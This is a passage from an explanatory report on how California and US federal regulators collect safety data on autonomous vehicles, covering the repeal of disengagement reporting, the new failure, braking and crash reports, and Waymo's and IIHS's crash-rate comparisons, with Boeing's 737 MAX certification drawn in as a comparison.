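| 80% freeway | Every takeover | 28 | 3,600 |
| City only | Confirmed mistakes | 10 | 10,000 |
| 80% freeway | Confirmed mistakes | 2.8 | 36,000 |

The software is identical in all four rows, yet the last rate looks 36 times as good as the first.

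Drivers can produce the same change without any simulation. If a company tells its drivers to wait until the car has clearly begun to make a mistake, they will stop taking over in the nine harmless situations, and the rate will improve tenfold. But they will also have less time to correct the tenth, which makes the roads slightly more dangerous. A company with cautious drivers will report a worse rate, partly because those drivers are protecting the public.

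The yearly reports included the circumstances and location of each reported disengagement, so a careful reader could adjust for some of this, but not for takeovers that a company had decided not to report or that a reluctant driver had never made. The DMV wrote in its final announcement that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Once they were public, though, anyone could divide each company's miles by its disengagements, and a company that cared about its rank had a reason to define disengagements narrowly.

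### The companies' objections and the repeal

The DMV published draft rules in August 2024 and formally proposed them in April 2025. Companies objected collectively to expanding disengagement reporting. They argued that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, especially when a driver is in the car, and so are less closely connected to safety than other measures. They added that disengagements overlapped with two other events the DMV wanted to count, system failures and immobilised vehicles, since the automated system stops driving in all three. The DMV accepted both arguments and removed the requirement from the rules that took effect on 28 April 2026.

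The problem raised in the comments is real, but it justifies a clearer definition at least as well as it justifies repeal. Companies already had to describe the circumstances of each disengagement. The DMV could have kept the count and added a required field separating routine stops, precautionary takeovers and failures. In the passage explaining the repeal, the department relies on the industry's comments and cites no analysis of the twelve years of filings.

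Precautionary takeovers also show where a trained person in the car stopped trusting it, which the overlap argument leaves out. Some of those judgements are wrong, but a cluster of them at one junction would be worth investigating, and it could appear before any system had failed or any car had stopped.

### Pony.ai and what a permit can enforce

In October 2021, a driverless test car from the robotaxi developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the Assembly's paper, the cause was tiny rounding errors in the car's calculations. A diagnostic check could mistake a harmless rounding difference for a sign that the car had lost track of its position. The automated system then shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

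The shutdown led to a crash when nobody was in the driver's seat. If an attentive test driver had been there, it might have been only one line in the company's next disengagement report. The software error would have been just as serious, which is a good argument for collecting reports of failures that drivers catch.

The DMV withdrew Pony.ai's permit soon after the crash was reported, without first having to prove that the vehicles were defective. NHTSA also investigated, which led to a recall of three vehicles. They could stay in use because Pony.ai had already corrected the code. The state restored the permit by late 2022 on the condition that a safety driver be present, but later suspended it again over violations involving the company's test drivers. Pony.ai has since moved its operations out of California.

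A permit therefore lets the state stop a company before investigating, and the company has a strong reason to cooperate. Under the 2026 rules, a company whose testing permit is suspended must stay off public roads until it has described how it dealt with the problem.

The state has rarely used this power. The Assembly's paper lists only two actions against manufacturers, one against Pony.ai and one against Cruise, which had misrepresented a crash. Neither was prompted by a poor disengagement rate. The paper omits Pegasus Technology Holdings, which failed to file a disengagement report for 2023 and, according to The Robot Report, faced suspension for it. Companies could therefore be penalized for not filing, but nothing in these cases suggests that they risked their permits by reporting a poor rate, and bad press was a greater threat to them than action by the DMV.

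### The reports that replaced disengagements

The new reporting duties depend on which permit a vehicle is using. Those below come from the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to manufacturers, and apply to a company that runs its own Level 4 robotaxis.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Robotaxi deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | No | No |
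| Immobilisations | No | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Police notices | Yes | Yes | Yes |

During testing, a company must also tell the DMV when it has no system failures, immobilisations, braking events or crashes to report for a period. This small change is useful because investigators can later check a report of "none" against the company's logs. Under the disclosure models discussed earlier, a company can benefit from staying silent because outsiders can't tell whether it has anything to hide.

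A company testing with a driver must report each time the driver took over because a malfunction kept the automated system from driving reliably. The company gives the time, the place and a plain-language description of the cause. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the new testing rules, requires companies to report these system failures whatever a simulation predicts would have happened next, so a company can no longer omit a failure because the simulated car came to no harm.

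The company still has to decide whether there was a malfunction. Suppose every sensor and computer is working, but the software predicts that a pedestrian will wait and she steps into the road. The definition includes "degraded" performance, and "software issue" is one of the causes a company can enter, so the DMV could reasonably expect a report. The company could also reasonably reply that the system worked as designed and the design was at fault.

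In Waymo's list for 2017, the 22 hardware and software problems would probably count under the new definition, and the disengagement caused by a reckless road user probably would not. The other 40 were unwanted manoeuvres, perception problems and wrong predictions, which would be reportable only if a mistaken judgement is a malfunction. Waymo could therefore report either 22 system failures or 62 for the same year of driving. California no longer asks companies to decide whether safety required a takeover, but they are still the first to decide whether the system failed.

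**Immobilisations.** A driverless vehicle is immobilised if it stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and has to be retrieved or driven away by a person at the scene or a remote driver. The company reports how long the vehicle was stopped, whether it was on rail tracks or in the way of emergency services, and what the company tried before a person moved it. The DMV previously knew of such stops only through social media and news reports. Local officials warned in 2023 that their own records, based on emergency calls, probably covered only a fraction of the total, because many stops happened late at night when few people were around to see them.

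San Francisco's power cut of December 2025 is hard to classify under this definition. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer, and emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, once waiting 53 minutes on hold. The Assembly's paper cites the blackout as an example of immobilisation but also says the cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot. A car that blocks a junction for twenty minutes and then drives on by itself does not meet the definition, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it.

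The rule is less clear when a remote assistant gets the car moving. An assistant gives the car advice or a new task without driving it, so the definition seems to exclude these cases. Yet the reporting form lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way of clearing the lane. Companies could interpret this differently, as they did with disengagements.

Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reported a new state rule that penalises companies when a vehicle blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. If officials rely on a company's own timing to apply the rule, they will need a way to check when the blockage began.

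The car's computers can automatically find every stop that meets the threshold for a hard-braking report, so the report doesn't depend on the test driver's judgement. The robotaxi's stop for a shadow in the earlier example met that threshold.

However, the more dangerous of two events can fall below the threshold. A company has to report braking at 6 metres per second squared for half a second, which slows the car by 3 metres per second, or about 7 miles per hour. It doesn't have to report braking at 4.9 for two seconds, which slows the car by 9.8 metres per second, or about 22 miles per hour, because the rate never passes 5.

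If both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second and the following driver is 15 metres behind and takes two seconds to react, the short, reportable stop leaves a gap of almost 10 metres. The driver can then avoid a crash by braking very gently, at about 0.5 metres per second squared. The longer stop leaves a gap of about 5 metres, closing at 9.8 metres per second, so the driver would have to brake at more than 9 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit of a car's tyres on a dry road.

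The DMV chose its threshold to avoid collecting reports of harmless or even skilful braking, and any threshold will produce odd cases near it. A second test based on the total loss of speed, such as 8 metres per second within two seconds, would be an easy improvement and would catch the longer stop.

The restriction to roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more leaves out many other events. The department justifies it by saying that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. But most automated driving in California has taken place in San Francisco, and the state's usual limit in residential and business districts is 25 miles per hour. A study cited in the Assembly's paper found that 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, which needless braking can cause.

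Companies do have to report the distance to the object that triggered the braking and how fast the car was approaching it. An analyst can often use these two figures to tell a necessary stop from an unnecessary one. For example, a car closing at 12 metres per second on an object 10 metres ahead would reach it in less than a second if it did not brake. The DMV had also proposed that companies explain in permit applications what caused each braking event and what they had done about it, but it dropped this because of the manual work involved.

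A count of failures means little without an exposure denominator, the amount of use you divide the count by to get a rate. Companies must now report the automated miles they drive under deployment permits as well as testing permits. This closes part of the largest gap in the old system, because the state can calculate how often deployed robotaxis crash or get stuck per mile.

Companies don't have to break down their mileage by type of road. Hard-braking reports cover only roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, but the mileage total includes every street, so a fleet that drives mostly on slower streets will have a low braking rate regardless of its software. The reports give each event's location to within about ten metres, but an analyst can't correct for easy routes without matching figures for where the cars drove uneventfully.

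Companies must send the DMV the full crash reports they file under the federal order, for both test and deployed vehicles. If the federal government withdraws its order, California will still require these reports on the same terms.

Since July 2026, a police officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer. This is the only one of the new reports that starts with someone outside the company, but after a traffic stop it reaches the DMV through the company. The officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to the company's representative, and the company must forward it within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The officer has to send the DMV a copy only when there was no traffic stop. The rules set no fine for the violation, so the notice mainly gives the DMV a reason to ask questions.

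### Mileage minimums and the safety case

The new rules require companies to complete the stages of testing in order, first with a test driver and then without one. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the minimum at each stage as 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 miles for trucks and other heavy vehicles. A company therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles before it can deploy ordinary vehicles.

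These minimums can reveal a car that fails often, but they provide very little evidence about rare and serious accidents. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a certain kind of failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure happens less than once in about 16,700 miles. After 100,000 miles the figure is 33,000, and after a truck's million miles it is 333,000. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. The rules also don't require the test miles to be free of failures.

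The miles a company drives with a test driver must cover the vehicle's whole operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions it is built for. This prevents a company from qualifying for city streets by driving only on empty freeways. The rule doesn't set how many miles the company must drive in each condition, so it can still do most of its driving where the car performs best.

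California's rules for heavy vehicles extend its reporting requirements to some out-of-state testing for the first time. Up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles required with a driver may come from other states, if the company supplies the same reports on failures, crashes and braking that California requires for testing in the state, and if the DMV judges that the driving conditions were similar. But the company chooses whether to count out-of-state miles, so one that had a bad year of testing in Texas can leave those miles out and do the required driving in California instead.

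The safety case is meant to provide evidence that mileage can't. A company has to describe its evidence on areas such as hardware failures, software design, cybersecurity and daily operations. Covington, a law firm that advises manufacturers, counts 14 required areas. One is how the company tests for dangerous situations, both known and unknown, so the state can now consider simulation and private-track work.

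The company gives the DMV a description of its safety evidence rather than the evidence itself. The description must include examples of safety incidents the company found and dealt with, and a company choosing its own examples will naturally choose ones it handled well. If the description says that a simulation covered a million difficult junctions, an official can't tell from it how the company selected the junctions or how many times it ran the test before it was satisfied. The DMV can ask for more information and bring in outside experts, so the strength of the requirement depends on whether it does so.

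The department must also decide how much evidence is enough. Before it grants a deployment permit, it has to find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury, and Covington points out that the rules don't define the phrase. Officials can therefore respond to new evidence, but a company has little idea which extra test would change their minds.

A safety case can also go out of date. The DMV proposed that companies submit a revised version within ten business days of any material change, but withdrew the proposal after companies replied that "material" was unclear and the work would be burdensome. The DMV now receives a new description only with an application or when it asks for one, and the software may change many times in between.

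### The first filings and the first restriction

Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports for deployed vehicles were due by 30 September. The DMV does not appear to have published any of these filings by early December. Its memo sets no date for publication, whereas the old reports came out every year. As with permit applications, people may be able to request redacted copies.

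The change also left a gap of almost nine months in the public record, between the end of the last disengagement reports in November 2025 and the start of the new monthly reports. Apart from crashes, the public may never learn much about what went wrong during testing in that period. The DMV will see some of it if a company applies for a driverless permit, because the application must include a year of data on system failures and braking events.

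The DMV has been quicker to use its new enforcement powers. Before 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it was reluctant to act on anything short of a disaster. It can now limit the size of a fleet or the places, hours and weather in which the fleet operates. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's vehicles from state freeways. Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the DMV considered the vehicles an "imminent hazard". The rules apply that term only to conditions likely to cause severe injury before officials can finish an investigation.

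The ban followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The new routine reports need not include such incidents. If the car hits nothing and keeps moving, there is no crash or immobilisation to report, and a company with a deployment permit files no reports of hard braking or, for a Level 4 robotaxi, of system failures. A police officer who sees the incident might write a notice. Otherwise the DMV has to hear of it from a road crew, a passenger or an online video, and then use its power to demand that the company identify every similar incident.

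## Self-certification and the evidence companies publish by choice

California's permits supplement the federal system of self-certification. Under a 1966 law, the manufacturer attaches a permanent label to each vehicle stating that it meets all the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards in force. The manufacturer may not attach the label if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the statement is false. In European countries, by contrast, an approval authority has to accept a new type of vehicle before anyone can sell it.

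NHTSA checks some of the labels afterwards by buying cars and testing them. It also looks for safety defects, which a car can have even if it meets every standard. Once a manufacturer decides that a defect exists, it has five working days to notify the agency, and it must then tell owners and fix the fault for free. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses, but most recalls begin when the company itself decides that something is wrong.

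The standards cover what engineers can measure on a track or in a laboratory, such as stopping distance and the force on a crash dummy. Regulators wrote them assuming a human would drive. The closest they come to covering driving software is a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which sets track tests with other vehicles and pedestrian dummies. No standard tests whether a car gives way at a junction or handles a construction zone correctly. A robotaxi company can therefore truthfully certify its cars without testing its driving software at all, and the certification label doesn't show how much testing it did.

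In 2025, the maker of a car with no steering wheel or pedals had to apply for a federal exemption, because the car could not meet some of the standards. Wolfe (2025), in *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, reported that the government was extending one exemption programme to vehicles built in the United States. A company that removes the driver but keeps the steering wheel doesn't need an exemption. The federal check before release therefore depends on the car's hardware, although the new risk comes from its software.

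### Voluntary safety self-assessments

NHTSA has mostly responded to this gap with guidance. *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) describes the agency as deliberately avoiding direct policy on automated vehicles, probably because it was waiting to see how the technology developed. In 2013, NHTSA recommended that states allow self-driving cars only for testing and set their own reporting requirements.

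In 2017 NHTSA invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments covering twelve topics. These include the conditions the driving system can handle, how it detects and responds to objects, what it does when something fails, and how the company validated it. Others include cybersecurity, crash protection, data recording and consumer education. The agency said it would not approve the documents and that companies did not have to wait for a reply before testing or deploying.

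The typical self-assessment is an illustrated brochure that describes the sensors, the training of test drivers and the company's general approach to simulation, but gives few failure rates and no passing thresholds. A company can write that it has simulated millions of miles without saying how many collisions occurred. A plaintiff may quote a false claim in court, so the company's lawyers have a reason to keep the wording general. California's safety-case descriptions cover many of the same topics, but state officials can ask for more information and refuse a permit.

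### Tesla and the driver-assistance boundary

Tesla sold a system called "Full Self-Driving" while telling the California DMV that it was driver assistance. In letters to the department in 2020, its lawyers classified the version for city streets as Level 2 and wrote that the final release would be too. The DMV accepted this at first, then told Tesla in early 2022 that it was reconsidering.

The classification is hard to dispute because SAE levels describe the roles the designer assigns to the system and the human, not how well the system drives. A car that drives across a city without help is still Level 2 if its maker designed it for constant supervision, and a much less capable prototype is Level 4 if its maker intends it to drive alone.

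As a result, Tesla owners could use the system at busy junctions without the training and disengagement reports that California required for testing the same manoeuvres under a permit. Tesla held a permit for testing with a driver but reported no automated test miles in California from 2020 to 2024.

An attentive driver can correct the software's mistakes, which is a reasonable argument for treating supervised systems differently from driverless ones. But *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, points out that supervising is monotonous, attention fades, and many drivers trust these systems too much. A system that rarely fails may make this worse, because the driver gets used to not having to intervene.

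Federal defect law applies to driver assistance, and NHTSA has used it. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because their driver-assistance software could, among other things, roll through stop signs or go straight on from a turn-only lane. In December 2023 it recalled more than two million because the controls on Autopilot, its basic driver-assistance system, might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla addressed both recalls with software updates. It was not required to prove that the second update worked before releasing it. Four months after that recall, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update worked, partly because updated cars had crashed.

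The DMV also pursued Tesla over its advertising. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled consumers. In February 2026 the DMV said that Tesla had corrected its marketing, and it dropped its threat to suspend the company's licence to sell cars. The case didn't reclassify the system as automated or bring it under the testing rules.

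By then Tesla was describing its technology differently from place to place. In June 2025 it started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. It reported crashes there to NHTSA as involving an automated system. Its ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a person behind the wheel, and at the end of 2025 Tesla had no California permit for driverless testing or deployment.

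California's revised rules make it easier to question a company's description of its system. The definition of an autonomous vehicle now includes an open-ended list of evidence the California DMV may use, such as demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media sources. If a company files its system as Level 2 but releases a film of the car driving with nobody watching the road, officials can now cite the film. They still have to decide what it proves about the design, and the rule doesn't specify how much evidence would outweigh the company's own account.

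Tesla has also published safety figures by choice. For years its quarterly reports compared the miles between crashes with Autopilot on to a national average. Drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, whereas the average covered every kind of road. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), a reprint of Waymo's own account, reports that the rate of fatal crashes in 50 American urban areas is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. A comparison like Tesla's could therefore make a system look much safer than human drivers even if it drove no better than they did.

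### Waymo's mileage and crash comparisons

Waymo publishes far more than this. On its online safety hub, it reports 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026 and lets anyone download the mileage by area and the identification number of every federal crash report it counted. An outsider can look up each crash and repeat the calculation.

*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and two other Waymo researchers, is the newest peer-reviewed study. It covers 127 million of those miles, up to September 2025. Waymo does an unusual amount of its driving at night and in dense areas, so the researchers compared it with humans driving at the same times and in the same places. They took 2023 crash records and mileage for human drivers in the counties that contain Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and used detailed traffic counts from the data company Inrix to estimate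 how much people drive at each hour. Between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends, human drivers were involved in crashes at 2.67 to 6.23 times the average rate.

Compared with that benchmark, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 86% fewer in which an airbag inflated, and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury (95% confidence interval 78% to 100%). Awan puts the difference at 359 injury crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 80 where human drivers would have had almost 440.

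The adjustment for place and time makes Waymo look better, but most of the 82% reduction remains without it. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver, so removing the adjustment would lower the reduction to between 69% and 75%.

The hub also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The adjusted rate is 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

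Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), yet the hub reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. The difference comes from the human benchmark, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The larger reduction therefore doesn't show that Waymo's software is better suited to San Francisco.

For serious injuries, the hub reports a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes. That implies about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. With so few crashes, the outcome of each one affects the percentage, and the hub lists a case as unknown if Waymo can't get the police report in time. But even if the true number were nine, the reduction would be about 84%.

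Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't list an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. This makes Waymo's data more like the police data, but it excludes one kind of harm a robotaxi can cause. If a Waymo brakes for a shadow and the driver behind swerves into a parked van, the crash goes into the federal database but not into Waymo's comparison.

Waymo's advantage over the benchmark varies by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169. Those 88 are nearly half of all its injury crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026), reporting on the IIHS study, noted that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers. Most of the 88 were therefore probably other drivers running into a Waymo. Some of those drivers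 were inattentive, but needless braking by Waymo's cars would produce the same pattern.

### What outside researchers found

IIHS, which is funded by insurers, analyzed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes with the automation switched on. They then judged from the details of each crash whether an ordinary person would have reported it to the police. An inflated airbag was enough to make a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who left the scene was not. Only 22% of the crashes counted as reportable.

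Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives crash rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Crashes with any injury | Broadest or most severe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | 81% fewer | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
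| Scanlon and colleagues, to September 2025 | 127 million | 82% fewer | 90% fewer serious or fatal crashes |
| Waymo's hub, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer | 95% fewer serious or fatal crashes |

The agreement on injury crashes is good evidence because IIHS classified the crashes itself. But IIHS still had to use Waymo's mileage figures, and more than four fifths of the miles on the hub were driven after the period its study covers.

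IIHS found a much smaller advantage in San Francisco, 35%, and a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where it had few crashes to count. Streetsblog USA suggested that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. If the city's police record few minor collisions, human drivers will seem safer there than they are. This problem also affects data on injury crashes, but less.

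Some critics object to comparing the cars with an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA called the human standard far too low. Waymo replies on its hub that comparing with the average shows how its cars change safety on real streets, and that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Both comparisons are sensible, but for different decisions. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis needs to know whether they will reduce injuries. A regulator judging whether a particular crash was acceptable might reasonably expect the car to do as well as a careful driver.

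The results also apply only to the driving Waymo has done. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that the cars operate only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The hub's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so it can't be used to judge the construction-zone incidents that led California to ban Waymo from freeways in November.

In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answered that we don't know. That is true of automated vehicles in general, because most companies haven't released the figures. But there is now strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers on the streets Waymo serves. Waymo itself says that fatal crashes are still too rare to compare directly.

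The journalist Timothy Lee said in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* that he could think of no obvious crash data Waymo was holding back. He agreed that outsiders should do more of the analysis, such as classifying human crashes in San Francisco, but noted that they already have the data they need.

### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out fifteen recommendations for studies that compare the crash records of automated vehicles and human drivers. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. Much of the checklist is about making sure that the two groups' crashes and mileage follow the same definitions and come from similar roads. Where researchers can't remove a bias, they should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the automated vehicle look worse. They should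 also describe the deployment, quantify the uncertainty, document each step well enough for others to repeat it, and be careful about drawing conclusions about severe crashes from minor ones.

Waymo's hub gives an example of how mismatched units can mislead. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look nearly 80% more dangerous.

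The checklist also recommends stating crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. A gain of 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate when it starts from 250,000, but cuts it by only a quarter when it starts from 750,000.

The lead author works for Waymo, and other authors came from Cruise, the truck developer Torc Robotics, the reinsurer Swiss Re, IIHS and several universities. The second author, Eric Teoh of IIHS, later led the institute's study of Waymo. Waymo therefore helped write the standard by which others judge its research, and the specialists who might check that research are few and know one another. The recommendations are ordinary good practice. Following them would expose a weak study by Waymo as readily as anyone else's, but they don't oblige a company to publish.

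### Why Waymo publishes and others don't

The obvious reason for Waymo to publish is that its results are good. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo employees, argues that wide recognition of the technology's safety would speed up its adoption. Waymo would benefit from that more than most companies. It has also driven enough miles for its results to be informative. At the human rate of serious crashes given on Waymo's safety hub, a company that had driven five million miles would expect about one, so even having none would prove little.

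Other companies may withhold safety data for commercial reasons. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of automated-vehicle companies who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. They found that lack of incentive was a bigger barrier to sharing these records than practical difficulty. The records are expensive to prepare and reveal how a company's models and tools work, so sharing them is contentious even between teams in the same firm. The employees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

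That better explains why a company would guard its sensor recordings than why it would hide its mileage. Competitors would like to know the size and growth of a fleet, and they could learn both from a mileage total for each city, but not how the company's software recognises a pedestrian. Individual trips are more sensitive, so Waymo adds up its miles within map cells of roughly a square kilometre to prevent anyone from following a single trip.

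Crash counts are of little use without mileage. IIHS attributed ten reportable crashes to Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. Zoox's crash rate would be more than twice the human rate if its cars had driven one million miles, but about a quarter of the human rate if they had driven ten million. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) makes the same point about the whole federal database, which doesn't record miles travelled.

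*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that file federal reports. This can show, for example, that junction crashes make up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. But a company that had ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so the method can't show which companies are safe.

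When a company publishes no result for a safety test, the silence is usually hard to interpret because the company may never have run the test. But any operator of self-driving cars knows how far its cars have gone and how often they have crashed. A large company that keeps its mileage secret for years therefore deserves more suspicion than one that hasn't published an optional test. Its secrecy is still weak evidence of a bad record, because it could also have a good record over only a small distance or want to hide expansion plans. California now receives mileage from every company with a permit, and publishing it would resolve much of the uncertainty about driving in that state.

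Because publication is voluntary, it is also unclear what Waymo would do if its results got worse. Its researchers recommend justifying the period that a study covers and publishing human benchmarks in advance, which make it harder to pick a flattering comparison later. Waymo has begun publishing benchmarks in advance for deaths. In these benchmarks, human drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of those in Boston, so the choice of city could determine the result of a comparison. The hub's regular updates also help, because people would notice if they stopped. Waymo still has no obligation to continue, however, and the hub has never covered needless braking or blocked roads.

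Goedicke and colleagues argue that companies testing on public roads should have to share data. Pedestrians and other drivers bear part of the risk of these tests, like people enrolled in a medical trial without their consent. They think the public should get some of the data in return, through a trusted intermediary, which would also let companies avoid repeating one another's dangerous experiments. The argument supports sharing information about hazards more strongly than releasing everything a car records, some of which would identify passers-by.

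### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, the manufacturer does much of the regulator's approval work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner design, but it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to check compliance on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than most officials could, and the agency doesn't have the staff to replace them, but they depend on the manufacturer for their salaries and careers. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

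The MAX had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing first designed it for high speeds and let it move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not.

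Investigators for a committee of the House of Representatives also found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA about the result of a 2012 simulator session, although several of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency had known of it. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react to a mistaken MCAS activation within about four seconds. In the session, one of its test pilots took more than ten, a delay the company judged could be catastrophic.

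Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS seem minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of a million dollars per plane if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX. In 2016 a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The agency agreed, unaware of how much the function had expanded. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the officials responsible for training.

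MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX for twenty months.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems that can move the controls without the pilot's input, and to update it as the design changes. Under the same law, the agency can't delegate the approval of a critical new feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The FAA also approves each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. These employees have the right to contact FAA staff directly, and the company can face penalties if a manager puts improper pressure on them.

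The FAA had already taken back one routine task from Boeing in 2019, the final inspection and certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing's employees to resume this work in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors do it in the other weeks, so the agency can compare the faults each group finds on the same production line.

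## Crash reporting after vehicles reach the road

Until 2021, NHTSA had no dependable way to learn that a car had crashed while software was driving it. Carmakers sent the agency quarterly reports on deaths and injuries, but the reports didn't identify vehicles with automation. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that a carmaker also had to report a death only if someone had already alleged a defect. In June 2021 the agency issued its Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The first version gave them a day to report serious crashes, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). NHTSA has amended the order three times, and the latest amendment took effect on 16 June 2025.

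### Who must report, and which crashes

In 2026 the order applied to 106 companies, including carmakers, software developers, parts suppliers and robotaxi operators. Private owners and drivers don't have to report anything.

A company must report a qualifying crash if the automation was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA also counts a failed attempt to switch the system on. The rule therefore covers some crashes in which the driver had been back in control for up to 30 seconds, and it prevents a company from leaving out a crash because its software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

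| What happened | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| An airbag inflated | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needed a tow | No report | Within 5 days |
| Damage above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
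| Less damage, and the automated car hit something or crashed alone | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The injured person or the inflated airbag can be in any vehicle involved in the crash. The reporting deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice", meaning information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

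NHTSA publishes the reports every month. To keep any of the three confidential items out of the public file, a company must send a separate request with its reasons. For the narrative, it must also bracket the exact words it wants withheld. The agency withholds the material until its chief counsel rules on the request. NHTSA also removes personal details, including the day of the crash.

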